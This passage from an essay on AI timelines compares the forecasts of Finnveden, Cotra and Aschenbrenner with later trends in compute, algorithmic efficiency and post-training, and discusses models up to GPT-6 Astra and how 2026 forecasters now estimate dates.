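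AI agents have found further savings, though smaller ones where people had already searched hard. METR had six models work on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1.5%, and most of the money went on experiments. In another version of the contest, Prime Intellect, an AI company, used about 14,000 hours of chip time to reduce the number of training steps by 2%. On the much newer nanochat code, Karpathy's agents had saved 11% in two days. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, so these results are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

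Byrnes asks whether researchers quickly get close to the most efficient way of doing something, or whether large gains remain that take thousands of person-years to find. This matters for takeoff speed because, in the first case, the initial version of a new kind of AI might already be nearly as efficient as possible. He thinks the history of language models supports the first view, apart from the invention of the Transformer. The speedrun doesn't clearly support either view. Its contestants achieved a 31-fold gain with less than one person-year of recorded work, but they relied on years of other people's research, and the later improvements showed no clear sign of running out.

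### What the savings would have bought on GPT-2's budget

The experiments show that better algorithms, text and engineering can make training much cheaper without replacing the Transformer. Suppose OpenAI had never spent more than $43,000 on a training run. If the full 600-fold saving also applied to larger models, in January 2026 that budget would have been worth 600 times GPT-2's original compute. This is between 5 × 10²³ and 11 × 10²³ FLOP by 2019 methods, depending on the number of passes, or about two to four times what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

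By this estimate, a lab with a fixed budget would have needed most of seven years to get from GPT-2 to something like GPT-3. OpenAI did it in 15 months by spending far more. If the lab had also been limited to 2019 chips, the savings by 2026 would have brought it to only between a third and two thirds of GPT-3's compute.

Even this probably overstates what a fixed budget could have achieved. The Chinchilla experiments included models ten times the size of GPT-2, and Hugging Face needed a 70-billion-parameter model to select the text that made nanochat cheap to train. If every developer had kept to $43,000 a run, many of the savings since 2019 would have come later or not at all.

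## Three attempts to turn the series into a date

OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in 15 months by spending much more, and several forecasters have tried to calculate when further growth of this kind will lead to transformative AI. Most of them work with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The wait is then

years = log(compute needed / compute available now) / log(yearly growth factor)

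If the target is 1,000 times today's effective compute, reaching it takes three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year and ten years if it doubles each year. The GPT series doesn't show what the target should be. Lukas Finnveden based his on test scores, Ajeya Cotra based hers on the human brain, and Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the models with schoolchildren.

### Finnveden's benchmark curves

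Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) uses the scores of the eight GPT-3 models to estimate how models that nobody had built would score. His target is a single model that gets near-perfect scores on almost all the tests in OpenAI's paper, with at most 100 examples of each in the prompt.

He couldn't simply plot the scores against model size. OpenAI had given all eight models the same amount of text, far more than the small ones needed, so the small ones did better than their size would suggest. He therefore plotted the scores against loss:

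1. He sorted the tests into 11 categories, rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and the best possible result as 1, and averaged the categories.
2. He fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the average, with the logarithm of the loss on the horizontal axis.
3. He used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how many parameters, how much text and how much compute each level of loss would take.

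In the third step, two of the 2020 laws contradict each other beyond about a trillion parameters. With so little training text, the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for parameters and text does. Finnveden used the law for parameters and text from that point on and assumed one pass over the training text.

He concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that five or six orders of magnitude would be enough, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software might reduce that to $10–100 billion, and five to ten years of cheaper hardware might reduce it to $1–10 billion. He didn't name a year, but these figures imply that a large company would become able to afford such a model sometime between 2025 and 2030.

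Finnveden thought a model this good could easily take over customer service, much of a personal assistant's work and routine help with research. He doubted that it could automate most of the economy, because none of the tests measures long-term planning or coming up with new scientific ideas. His rough date is therefore not a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

Later work supports his use of an average. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by Epoch AI, finds that overall scores follow a fairly smooth S-curve across 36 model sizes and five orders of magnitude of compute.

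Training compute has also grown roughly on the schedule he expected. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, just past Finnveden's minimum. At that rate, the five or six orders of magnitude would be complete between 2027 and 2029.

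DeepMind's Chinchilla results lowered the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A commenter on Finnveden's 2022 follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, estimated by eye that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had taken 10²⁷ under the old scaling laws. This is roughly right for a model that follows the original advice on dividing compute between model size and training text, but Finnveden's projection already gave large models much more text than that. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, his 10²⁷ FLOP model wastes less than two thirds of its compute, so his budgets were too high by a factor of about three, not 100.

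His forecast was about scaling up GPT-3 and prompting it with examples. No developer has tested exactly that, because later models also had post-training.

### Cotra's estimate from the brain

Cotra wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, between May 2019 and July 2020, and had nearly finished when GPT-3 appeared. She bases her target on the brain rather than extrapolating it from the GPT series. According to Finnveden's summary of her central method, she estimates how many operations the brain performs per second and multiplies by ten, because artificial networks are probably less efficient. She then converts the result into a number of parameters, using the ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks.

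Cotra assumed that the amount of training data grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, largely on the basis of Kaplan and colleagues' results. She also had to decide how much experience makes up one training example, which she calls the effective horizon length. GPT-3 can learn from every token, and a person takes about a quarter of a second to process one. If it takes an hour to tell whether a strategy is working on a task, each example is 14,400 times as long, and training takes 14,400 times as much compute.

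Cotra took a weighted average of several such estimates, including one based on all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

GPT-3 therefore had a limited role in the report. It was the example of a model with a very short horizon, and research on similar models supplied the formula for training data. Finnveden's later extrapolation reached near-perfect scores at about the number of parameters that Cotra considered most likely for transformative AI, which he counted as some evidence for her estimate. The evidence is weak, since it assumes that near-perfect scores on a few dozen language tests show human-level performance on short tasks.

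*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raised Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. The GPT series matters more here, because she now gave explicit weight to a "GPT-N" scenario in which developers scale up language models to roughly the size of a brain. For the short-horizon estimate in her report, she had assumed an average of about 32 seconds per example, but the figure for a language model is about one second. The scenario therefore takes about 1/32 of the compute, which brings the date forward by a little under three years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute implied by her report.

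Her main reason for the change, however, was a lower target rather than GPT-N. She had previously imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, which could then speed up everything else. She also corrected her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by almost a factor of ten, equivalent to nearly two years of growth at the same rate.

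Continued success with larger models changed her forecast only modestly, because her report had already assumed an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would produce transformative AI with a large but not astronomical amount of compute. She did take some benchmark results as evidence for earlier dates, because models had improved faster than forecasters predicted.

### How Cotra's forecast has fared

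Scott Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a comparison by John Crox of the growth that Cotra expected with later estimates from Epoch AI:

| Yearly growth | Cotra's report | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

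(The 2.8 is the total divided by the algorithmic rate.)

On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the error comes from algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, equivalent to 1.7-fold progress a year. She lowered this to about 1.3-fold because she thought progress would be faster on narrow tests with clear scores than on a transformative system. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

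Alexander describes the gap between effective compute in 2020 and the target as about twelve orders of magnitude. Effective compute would reach the target in about 2042 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2032 if it grew 10.7-fold. This calculation is cruder than Cotra's model, which spreads its probability over many targets. A later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which allowed AI to speed up AI research, gave a median of 2043. Crox got 2030 when he put the newer growth rates into Davidson's version.

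Alexander says that 2030 "matches the current vibes", but agreement with other people's forecasts doesn't confirm a date. The newer rate for algorithms, which is close to the 2.7-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models, is also uncertain, and Whitfill's objection to their method applies to it too. If the true rate were 1.6-fold, effective compute would have grown 5.8-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and covering the twelve orders of magnitude would take about 16 years.

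The target is even less certain than the rate, so a better estimate of the rate would not make the date precise. Finnveden gives Cotra's 80% range for the number of parameters, N, as 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸. Because training data grows as N^0.8, compute grows as N^1.8, and the range covers nearly twelve orders of magnitude of compute. Even at 10.7-fold growth a year, the two ends are more than 11 years apart, and at Cotra's original rate they are 21 years apart.

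### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021, arguing that the people who build the first general AI will use an approach that today's forecasters don't know and that uses computing power differently. The amount of computing power needed to train a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020 would then be irrelevant. He also thought that an estimate based on current methods would usually be too high, because researchers look for methods that need less computing power and seldom forget the ones they have found.

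Yudkowsky reasoned that if algorithms improved as slowly as Cotra assumed, a design from before the Transformer should have matched GPT-2 with only about twice GPT-2's compute. He suspected that this figure was far too low, and the curves that Gundlach and colleagues later fitted support him. They imply a factor of roughly 500 at GPT-2's level, which is hard to reconcile with two even allowing for the long extrapolation.

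Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report doesn't assume anyone will use the brain-sized network. Once developers can afford one way of building transformative AI, somebody will probably build it that way or a cheaper way. He therefore treats the estimate as a "soft upper bound" on the wait, which a new method can only shorten.

This is a good answer to the complaint about unknown methods, but it holds only if the expensive method works, which Yudkowsky also doubted. He guessed that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, so that "it behaves like GPT-4 would, but not much better". If he was right, the calculation wouldn't even give an upper bound. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from the GPT design would probably work, given enough compute and decades of further invention.

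Treating 2052 as an upper bound also makes the report less informative than people wanted, because that bound is compatible with transformative AI in 2030 or 2050. Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate, because she thought practical obstacles might offset the chance of finding a method that needs less compute.

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date because forecasters have long tended to place strong AI about 30 years in the future. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away and that some other readers of the report expected 15 or fewer. He added that "a few decades" might have been a sensible forecast for most of that time. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level machines between 2010 and 2020, which would be a fairly good guess if they arrived in the 2030s.

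Alexander thinks that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared by 2026. The largest change was letting models compute for longer before answering, and he doesn't think it was large enough to invalidate the forecast. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050 either way, because researchers would find something better if deep learning took that long. Alexander thinks this part of the argument has held up well.

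### Aschenbrenner's schoolchildren

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute. He compares GPT-2 with a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, with a smart high-school student. An abstract for his talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab puts growth at about half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms, which together multiply effective compute by about ten each year.

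He adds gains from "unhobbling", or removing limits on how a model can use its abilities, for example by giving it tools or more time to work on an answer. He expects these trends to produce another jump of the same size by 2027, driven by three to six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. He calls AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the work of human experts) by that year "strikingly plausible".

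His growth rate has held up well. It is almost the same as the 10.7-fold a year in Crox's comparison, and training compute alone has grown faster than he assumed. Tenfold growth a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 gives 4.8 orders of magnitude, which is within his range. The deadline hasn't passed, so nobody can yet say whether the jump in ability will follow.

He reaches an earlier date than Cotra's corrected model mainly because his target is closer. The compute trend doesn't show that three to six orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 would be enough for AGI. He bases that claim on the comparison with children, which has several problems.

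Children and language models don't acquire abilities in the same order. GPT-3 could write short news items, which no preschooler can do, yet Alexander's five-year-old beat an improved version of it on Marcus's questions about everyday reasoning. Karpathy compared a model at GPT-2's level to a kindergartener. GPT-3 took over 100 times as much compute as GPT-2, so models that far apart can seem to match a child of the same age, depending on what one asks them.

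School years are also not a unit of ability. A 30-year-old, who may well be an expert, is 13 years older than a 17-year-old, just as a 17-year-old is 13 years older than a 4-year-old, but people learn differently after 17. Much of what a 30-year-old engineer or doctor knows comes from years of supervised work, with long projects and feedback that arrives months later. Aschenbrenner's comparison gives no reason to expect the next few orders of magnitude to supply this kind of learning as readily as earlier ones supplied school subjects.

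The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 also included changes that Aschenbrenner didn't measure in orders of magnitude (OOMs). GPT-4 had post-training, unlike GPT-2, so some of the apparent growth from preschooler to high-school student came from what he calls unhobbling. A similar jump would require similar gains from unhobbling, and he gives no rate for them. He advises people whom AI keeps surprising to "start counting the OOMs". Counting them is a reasonable way to forecast compute, but it can't test the added assumption that they convert into human ages.

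### How fast compute can grow

Some people expected a much faster increase than any of these three forecasts assumed. Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) proposed that companies could already build far more powerful systems but had not realised it. He thought GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

Companies could have paid for a training run with 100 times GPT-3's compute. At Finnveden's prices, it would have cost about $130 million, while Google spent roughly $30 billion a year on research and development. But nine months later, nobody had announced a run close to that size, and Jones by then considered his own post "shrill". Google had presented a model with more parameters, but without a comparable increase in compute. Gwern's explanation was that nobody in charge at the relevant companies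 really believed in scaling. Training compute then grew fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes almost three years.

Companies have since become willing to spend, and physical limits matter more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still shows training compute growing fivefold a year. But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates that rate from 2024, after a surge in 2023. If it continues, the installed stock of chips will eventually grow at about the same rate.

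Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while because developers can train for longer and use a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. It also estimates that the leading models will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) finds that other users have most of the world's AI chips, so the leading companies still have room to increase their share.

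Larger projects also take longer to prepare. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| Spending on compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
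| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory substantially | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory from scratch | 4–5 years |

GPT-3 belonged in the first row. OpenAI could decide to train it and start as soon as the code and data were ready. A developer that needs a new power plant has to commit to it years before knowing how good the preceding model will be, and investors may want to see income from that model first.

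Spending and power are still growing quickly. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Internally, OpenAI expects its data centers to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power would grow faster than that with more efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

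This growth can't continue for long. If OpenAI kept tripling its $50 billion in spending every year, it would spend $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029, which it could do only if AI earned enormous sums by then. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicts that compute growth will start slowing in about four years, which also points to 2029.

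The supply of text could slow progress earlier. In 2020 Finnveden counted slightly more than a trillion tokens in Common Crawl and thought developers could find at least ten times as many in books, other web pages and private sources. Under his scaling law, models five or six orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3 would need 40 to 110 trillion tokens. A reader commenting on Cotra's update cited an estimate that only 3.2 trillion tokens are publicly available, while a typical transformative model in her report would need 22 trillion data points. Another reader expected researchers to find ways for models to learn more from the same text, because Chinchilla had made this a priority. Developers can also use video, recorded speech and feedback on the model's own work, though a model may learn less from these per unit of compute.

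### The wait for another factor of 1,000

Suppose that some ability requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. Compute for notable models has historically grown 4.1-fold a year, and estimates of algorithmic progress include 1.6-fold and 3-fold a year. With the slower rate for algorithms, effective compute grows 4.1 × 1.6 = 6.56-fold a year, and the wait is log(1,000) / log(6.56), or 3.7 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates:

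| Growth in physical compute | Wait if algorithms add 1.6-fold a year | Wait if algorithms add 3-fold a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold a year | 3.7 years | 2.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 2.5-fold a year (current growth in chip sales) | 5.0 years | 3.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 1.4-fold a year | 8.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.8 years |
| No growth | 14.7 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |

While compute grows quickly, two forecasters who disagree about how much algorithms contributed to the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 should still expect the same ability at dates less than a year apart. Once compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, their dates differ by nearly four years, because the forecaster who credits mostly scale should expect a much longer delay than the one who credits algorithms.

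The table treats compute and algorithms as independent, which probably makes the waits in the lower rows too short. Part of the measured algorithmic progress is the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, which grows with compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' fits, this advantage grows about 1.6-fold a year when compute grows 4.1-fold, but only about 1.12-fold when compute grows 1.4-fold. If all of the measured progress depended on compute in this way, the wait in the third row would be about 15 years instead of 8.6. That is an extreme case, since researchers also find improvements that work at any scale, but a slowdown in spending could slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress.

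Slower growth also means that a mistake about the target shifts the date further. If the ability turns out to need 10,000 times today's effective compute instead of 1,000, it arrives 11 months later in the fastest case in the table, but almost three years later if compute grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 1.6-fold.

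## What GPT-4 to GPT-6 did to the argument

In 2020, people who reasoned from GPT-3 expected each later GPT to be a much larger version of the one before. GPT-4 (March 2023) fitted that expectation. GPT-5 (August 2025) did not, and OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). These models are a fairly good test of whether loss keeps falling with scale, but a much poorer test of whether scale is enough.

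### GPT-4's loss, predicted in advance

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 64 times GPT-3's. OpenAI predicted the model's final loss before training had got far. As *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, its researchers trained smaller models by the same method, some with only a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the unavoidable loss and b is negative. The researchers made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any of its partial results. They then measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training text, and the prediction was very accurate.

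A ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about what the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 XL took. So runs of a size OpenAI could already do in 2020 were enough to predict the loss of a 2023 model. This is better evidence for smooth scaling than GPT-3 was, because the prediction came before the result. But it is evidence only about loss, and outsiders can't check how much of the drop in loss came from a better design, because OpenAI withheld the architecture.

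GPT-4 also used four to four and a half orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-2. In the earlier illustration with Bayes' rule, getting that far without a stall raised the probability that scale suffices from 20% to 53%. If a stall could come anywhere in the first ten orders of magnitude instead of the first five, the probability rises only to 27%. Both figures are too high, because some of what GPT-4 could do came from post-training rather than scale.

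### From human ratings to trained reasoning

At first, post-training mainly meant learning from human ratings. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the language model to get higher predicted ratings, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This teaches the model few new facts and mostly removes the guesswork about what a prompt calls for, which was nost's complaint about testing GPT-3 with prompts.

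With o1, in September 2024, OpenAI introduced models that it had trained to reason at length before answering. Users could already prompt a model to write out its working. The new part was to use reinforcement learning to make the working better. OpenAI hasn't published its exact procedure, but a simple version goes like this:

1. The model makes, say, 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, each with its own written working.
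2. A program checks the final answers and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.
4. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences.

The procedure works only if the model sometimes succeeds. When all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has about an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but one that solves it one time in a thousand has a chance of under 2%.

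Neither kind of training replaces the Transformer. Both are changes to the training procedure and so count as algorithmic progress.

### A better model from less compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a forum post, puts its training compute at about ten times GPT-4's, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another post, *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶. GPT-5 followed six months later and did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. The version number therefore no longer tracked scale. It also no longer referred to a single network, because GPT-5 was a family of models with a router that chose which one handled each prompt.

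Epoch AI attributes this to developers' neglect of post-training. Most had spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the next-token stage, as on post-training. Once the new reasoning methods were available, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, at a small fraction of the cost. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million, a compute-equivalent gain of roughly nine. By comparison, the Chinchilla correction would have reduced GPT-3's training compute by a factor of 1.6 to 3.

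The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because researchers calculated Chinchilla's from loss, whereas reasoning training improves scores on tasks. Epoch AI warns that the size of the reasoning gain varies by benchmark and is estimated from limited data.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the problems to train on and the compute for experiments, while competitors were ahead of it in coding. Post-training also couldn't keep delivering gains for so little compute. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training within eight months, and tripling it again would then take about as much compute as scaling up pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

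### Did scale need new ideas?

GPT-4.5 looks like a case where scale alone wasn't enough. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for it as for GPT-4, but in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes the company found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which took more than three times GPT-4's compute, didn't clearly beat the best models either. Someone who had extrapolated only size from the GPT series would have expected the largest models to lead, and could not have predicted when a new training method would arrive.

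In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow disputes that GPT-4.5 fell short of the trend. Meta released eight Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024. Its methods had little time to change, so the models show fairly well how benchmark scores depend on compute. When tmychow extrapolated that relationship to ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or slightly better. On this evidence, making models larger still improved them, but developers had found a much cheaper way to improve them.

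Defenders of scale can also point out that the new ideas were modest. Reinforcement learning is much older than GPT-3, and checking answers automatically is not a theory of reasoning. The method became effective once the underlying models could sometimes succeed, and they had reached that point largely through scale.

It is less clear how large the underlying model had to be. *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* puts the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is ten times GPT-3's compute but only a seventh of GPT-4's. DeepSeek used 15 trillion tokens of text, 50 times as many as GPT-3 had, and methods that had improved over several years. So reasoning training doesn't need the largest base model available, and much of what it does need came from more text and better algorithms.

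If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about 17 months to increase it tenfold. So if reasoning training improved models as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have, reasoning models arrived roughly 17 months before scale alone would have produced equally good ones. That is a valuable gain, but far smaller than the Transformer's appears to have been. The estimate fails for any task that a larger model without reasoning training could never do, and nobody has trained one large enough to find out which tasks those are.

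GPT-4 to GPT-6 count against the simple form of the scaling hypothesis, since developers didn't reach the present level of capability just by enlarging GPT-3 and training it on more text. The models are consistent with the narrower claim that nobody had to replace the Transformer.

### Epoch AI's index and the missing compute figures

Outsiders can no longer judge how good a model is from its compute, so many of them use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

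| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 (full version) | No firm estimate | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5's 2 to 6 × 10²⁶ | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No estimate | 167 |

The index rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and by about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Epoch AI dates the faster pace to April 2024, five months before o1. A change of slope in noisy data is hard to date to within a few months, so the timing neither confirms nor rules out reasoning models as the cause. The index also doesn't show what score would correspond to transformative AI, just as the perplexity chart didn't show what perplexity would make a model good enough to sell.

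No compute estimate exists for the closed models of 2026. To make one, an outsider needs either the number of parameters and tokens or the number of chips, their utilisation and the length of the run. The companies publish none of these. Reinforcement learning makes the usual method of estimating compute from parameters and tokens harder to apply, because the model generates much of its own training text, and each attempt at a problem takes compute even if training doesn't use it.

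It is also unclear what to count as a model's training compute. A company can train a large model and use its output to teach a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the large model's compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship's final training run shrank. So nobody outside OpenAI can check Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5.

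### What GPT-6 Astra can and cannot do

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that operates a computer much as an office worker would, filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing data, and installing and testing software. In OpenAI's own simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work, it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can do far more than GPT-3 could, but it would still need supervision because it failed more than a quarter of these tasks.

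GPT-6 Astra's most famous score, on ARC-AGI-3, depends on the software around the model. The test is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports 62.7% with the test's standard interface and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The higher score shows what the complete system can do, but the lower one is fairer for comparing models.

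Researchers have also started using the model in theoretical physics. Inc. Russia reports that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with Astra on an 83-page paper about quantising gravity, published on 25 November 2026, and that Nathaniel Craig used it to propose a way to put the Standard Model on a lattice. Other physicists are still debating the gravity paper, and Craig says his approach needs more work. The most striking claim of that month involves Anthropic's Claude instead. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. By 27 November, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of technical checks, and the main ones succeeded. The Clay Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not yet recognised it.

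In November OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that it scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

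Independent assessments do not call Astra transformative. MindStudio, a software vendor, writes that Astra's scores don't settle whether it is AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Marcus disputes outright that it is. Transformative AI is a harder standard than AGI because it depends on a model's effect on the world, which nobody could observe in full within three months of a release.

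### Scoring "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it"

Orthonormal's 2020 forecast extrapolated the growth from GPT-1 to GPT-3, so it is fairer to ask whether a model on that trend exists than to judge the forecast by the model named "GPT-6". If the name is taken literally, the forecast was wrong about GPT-6 but could still be right about GPT-7.

Compute grew about 4,500-fold over the two steps from GPT-1 to GPT-3, which averages 67-fold a step. Three more steps of that size lead from GPT-3 to a GPT-6 with

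3.15 × 10²³ × 67³ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The estimate of GPT-1's training compute is uncertain. If it was 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 7 × 10¹⁹, the average step is 56-fold and GPT-6 needs about 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest published estimate in September 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, so a GPT-6 on the trend would need 110 to 190 times as much compute. Even after a year of fivefold growth, the largest run would have been 20 to 40 times too small when Astra appeared. At that pace, somebody would train a GPT-6 in the 2020 sense in the second half of 2028 and a GPT-7 around 2031, though growth may well slow before then.

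The name was used before there was a model of the forecast scale, so the forecast about scale remains untested. Sceptics can't cite Astra as proof that a model on the old trend would fall short, nor can enthusiasts attribute its abilities to following that trend.

Counting better algorithms changes the result again. In the six years and four months between GPT-3 and Astra, algorithms improved about 20-fold if the rate was 1.6-fold a year, and about 1,000-fold if it was 3-fold. If Astra took only as much compute as Grok 4, matching it with 2020 methods would take between 10²⁸ and 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is between a tenth of and nine times the compute needed for a GPT-6. If the faster rate is right, the forecast has been tested, and GPT-6 did not do what it predicted. But anyone who counts this way has to accept that much of the improvement came from new methods, which fits poorly with a forecast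 that no more breakthroughs were needed.

The wording "might do it" also limits what any result can show. A forecaster who gave the two models together a 30% chance of succeeding would lose little in scoring if both failed. Orthonormal gave no probability, so only the suggestion that no further cognitive breakthrough was needed can be scored, and the score depends on whether trained reasoning counts as one.

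### What forecasters of 2026 use instead

Few current forecasts start from GPT version numbers. The AI Futures Project, the group around Daniel Kokotajlo, based its early 2026 forecasts on task length. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought that task length doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an automated coder needed to handle tasks of one year instead of three. With a four-month doubling time, the shorter task requirement alone brings the date forward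 by about six months.

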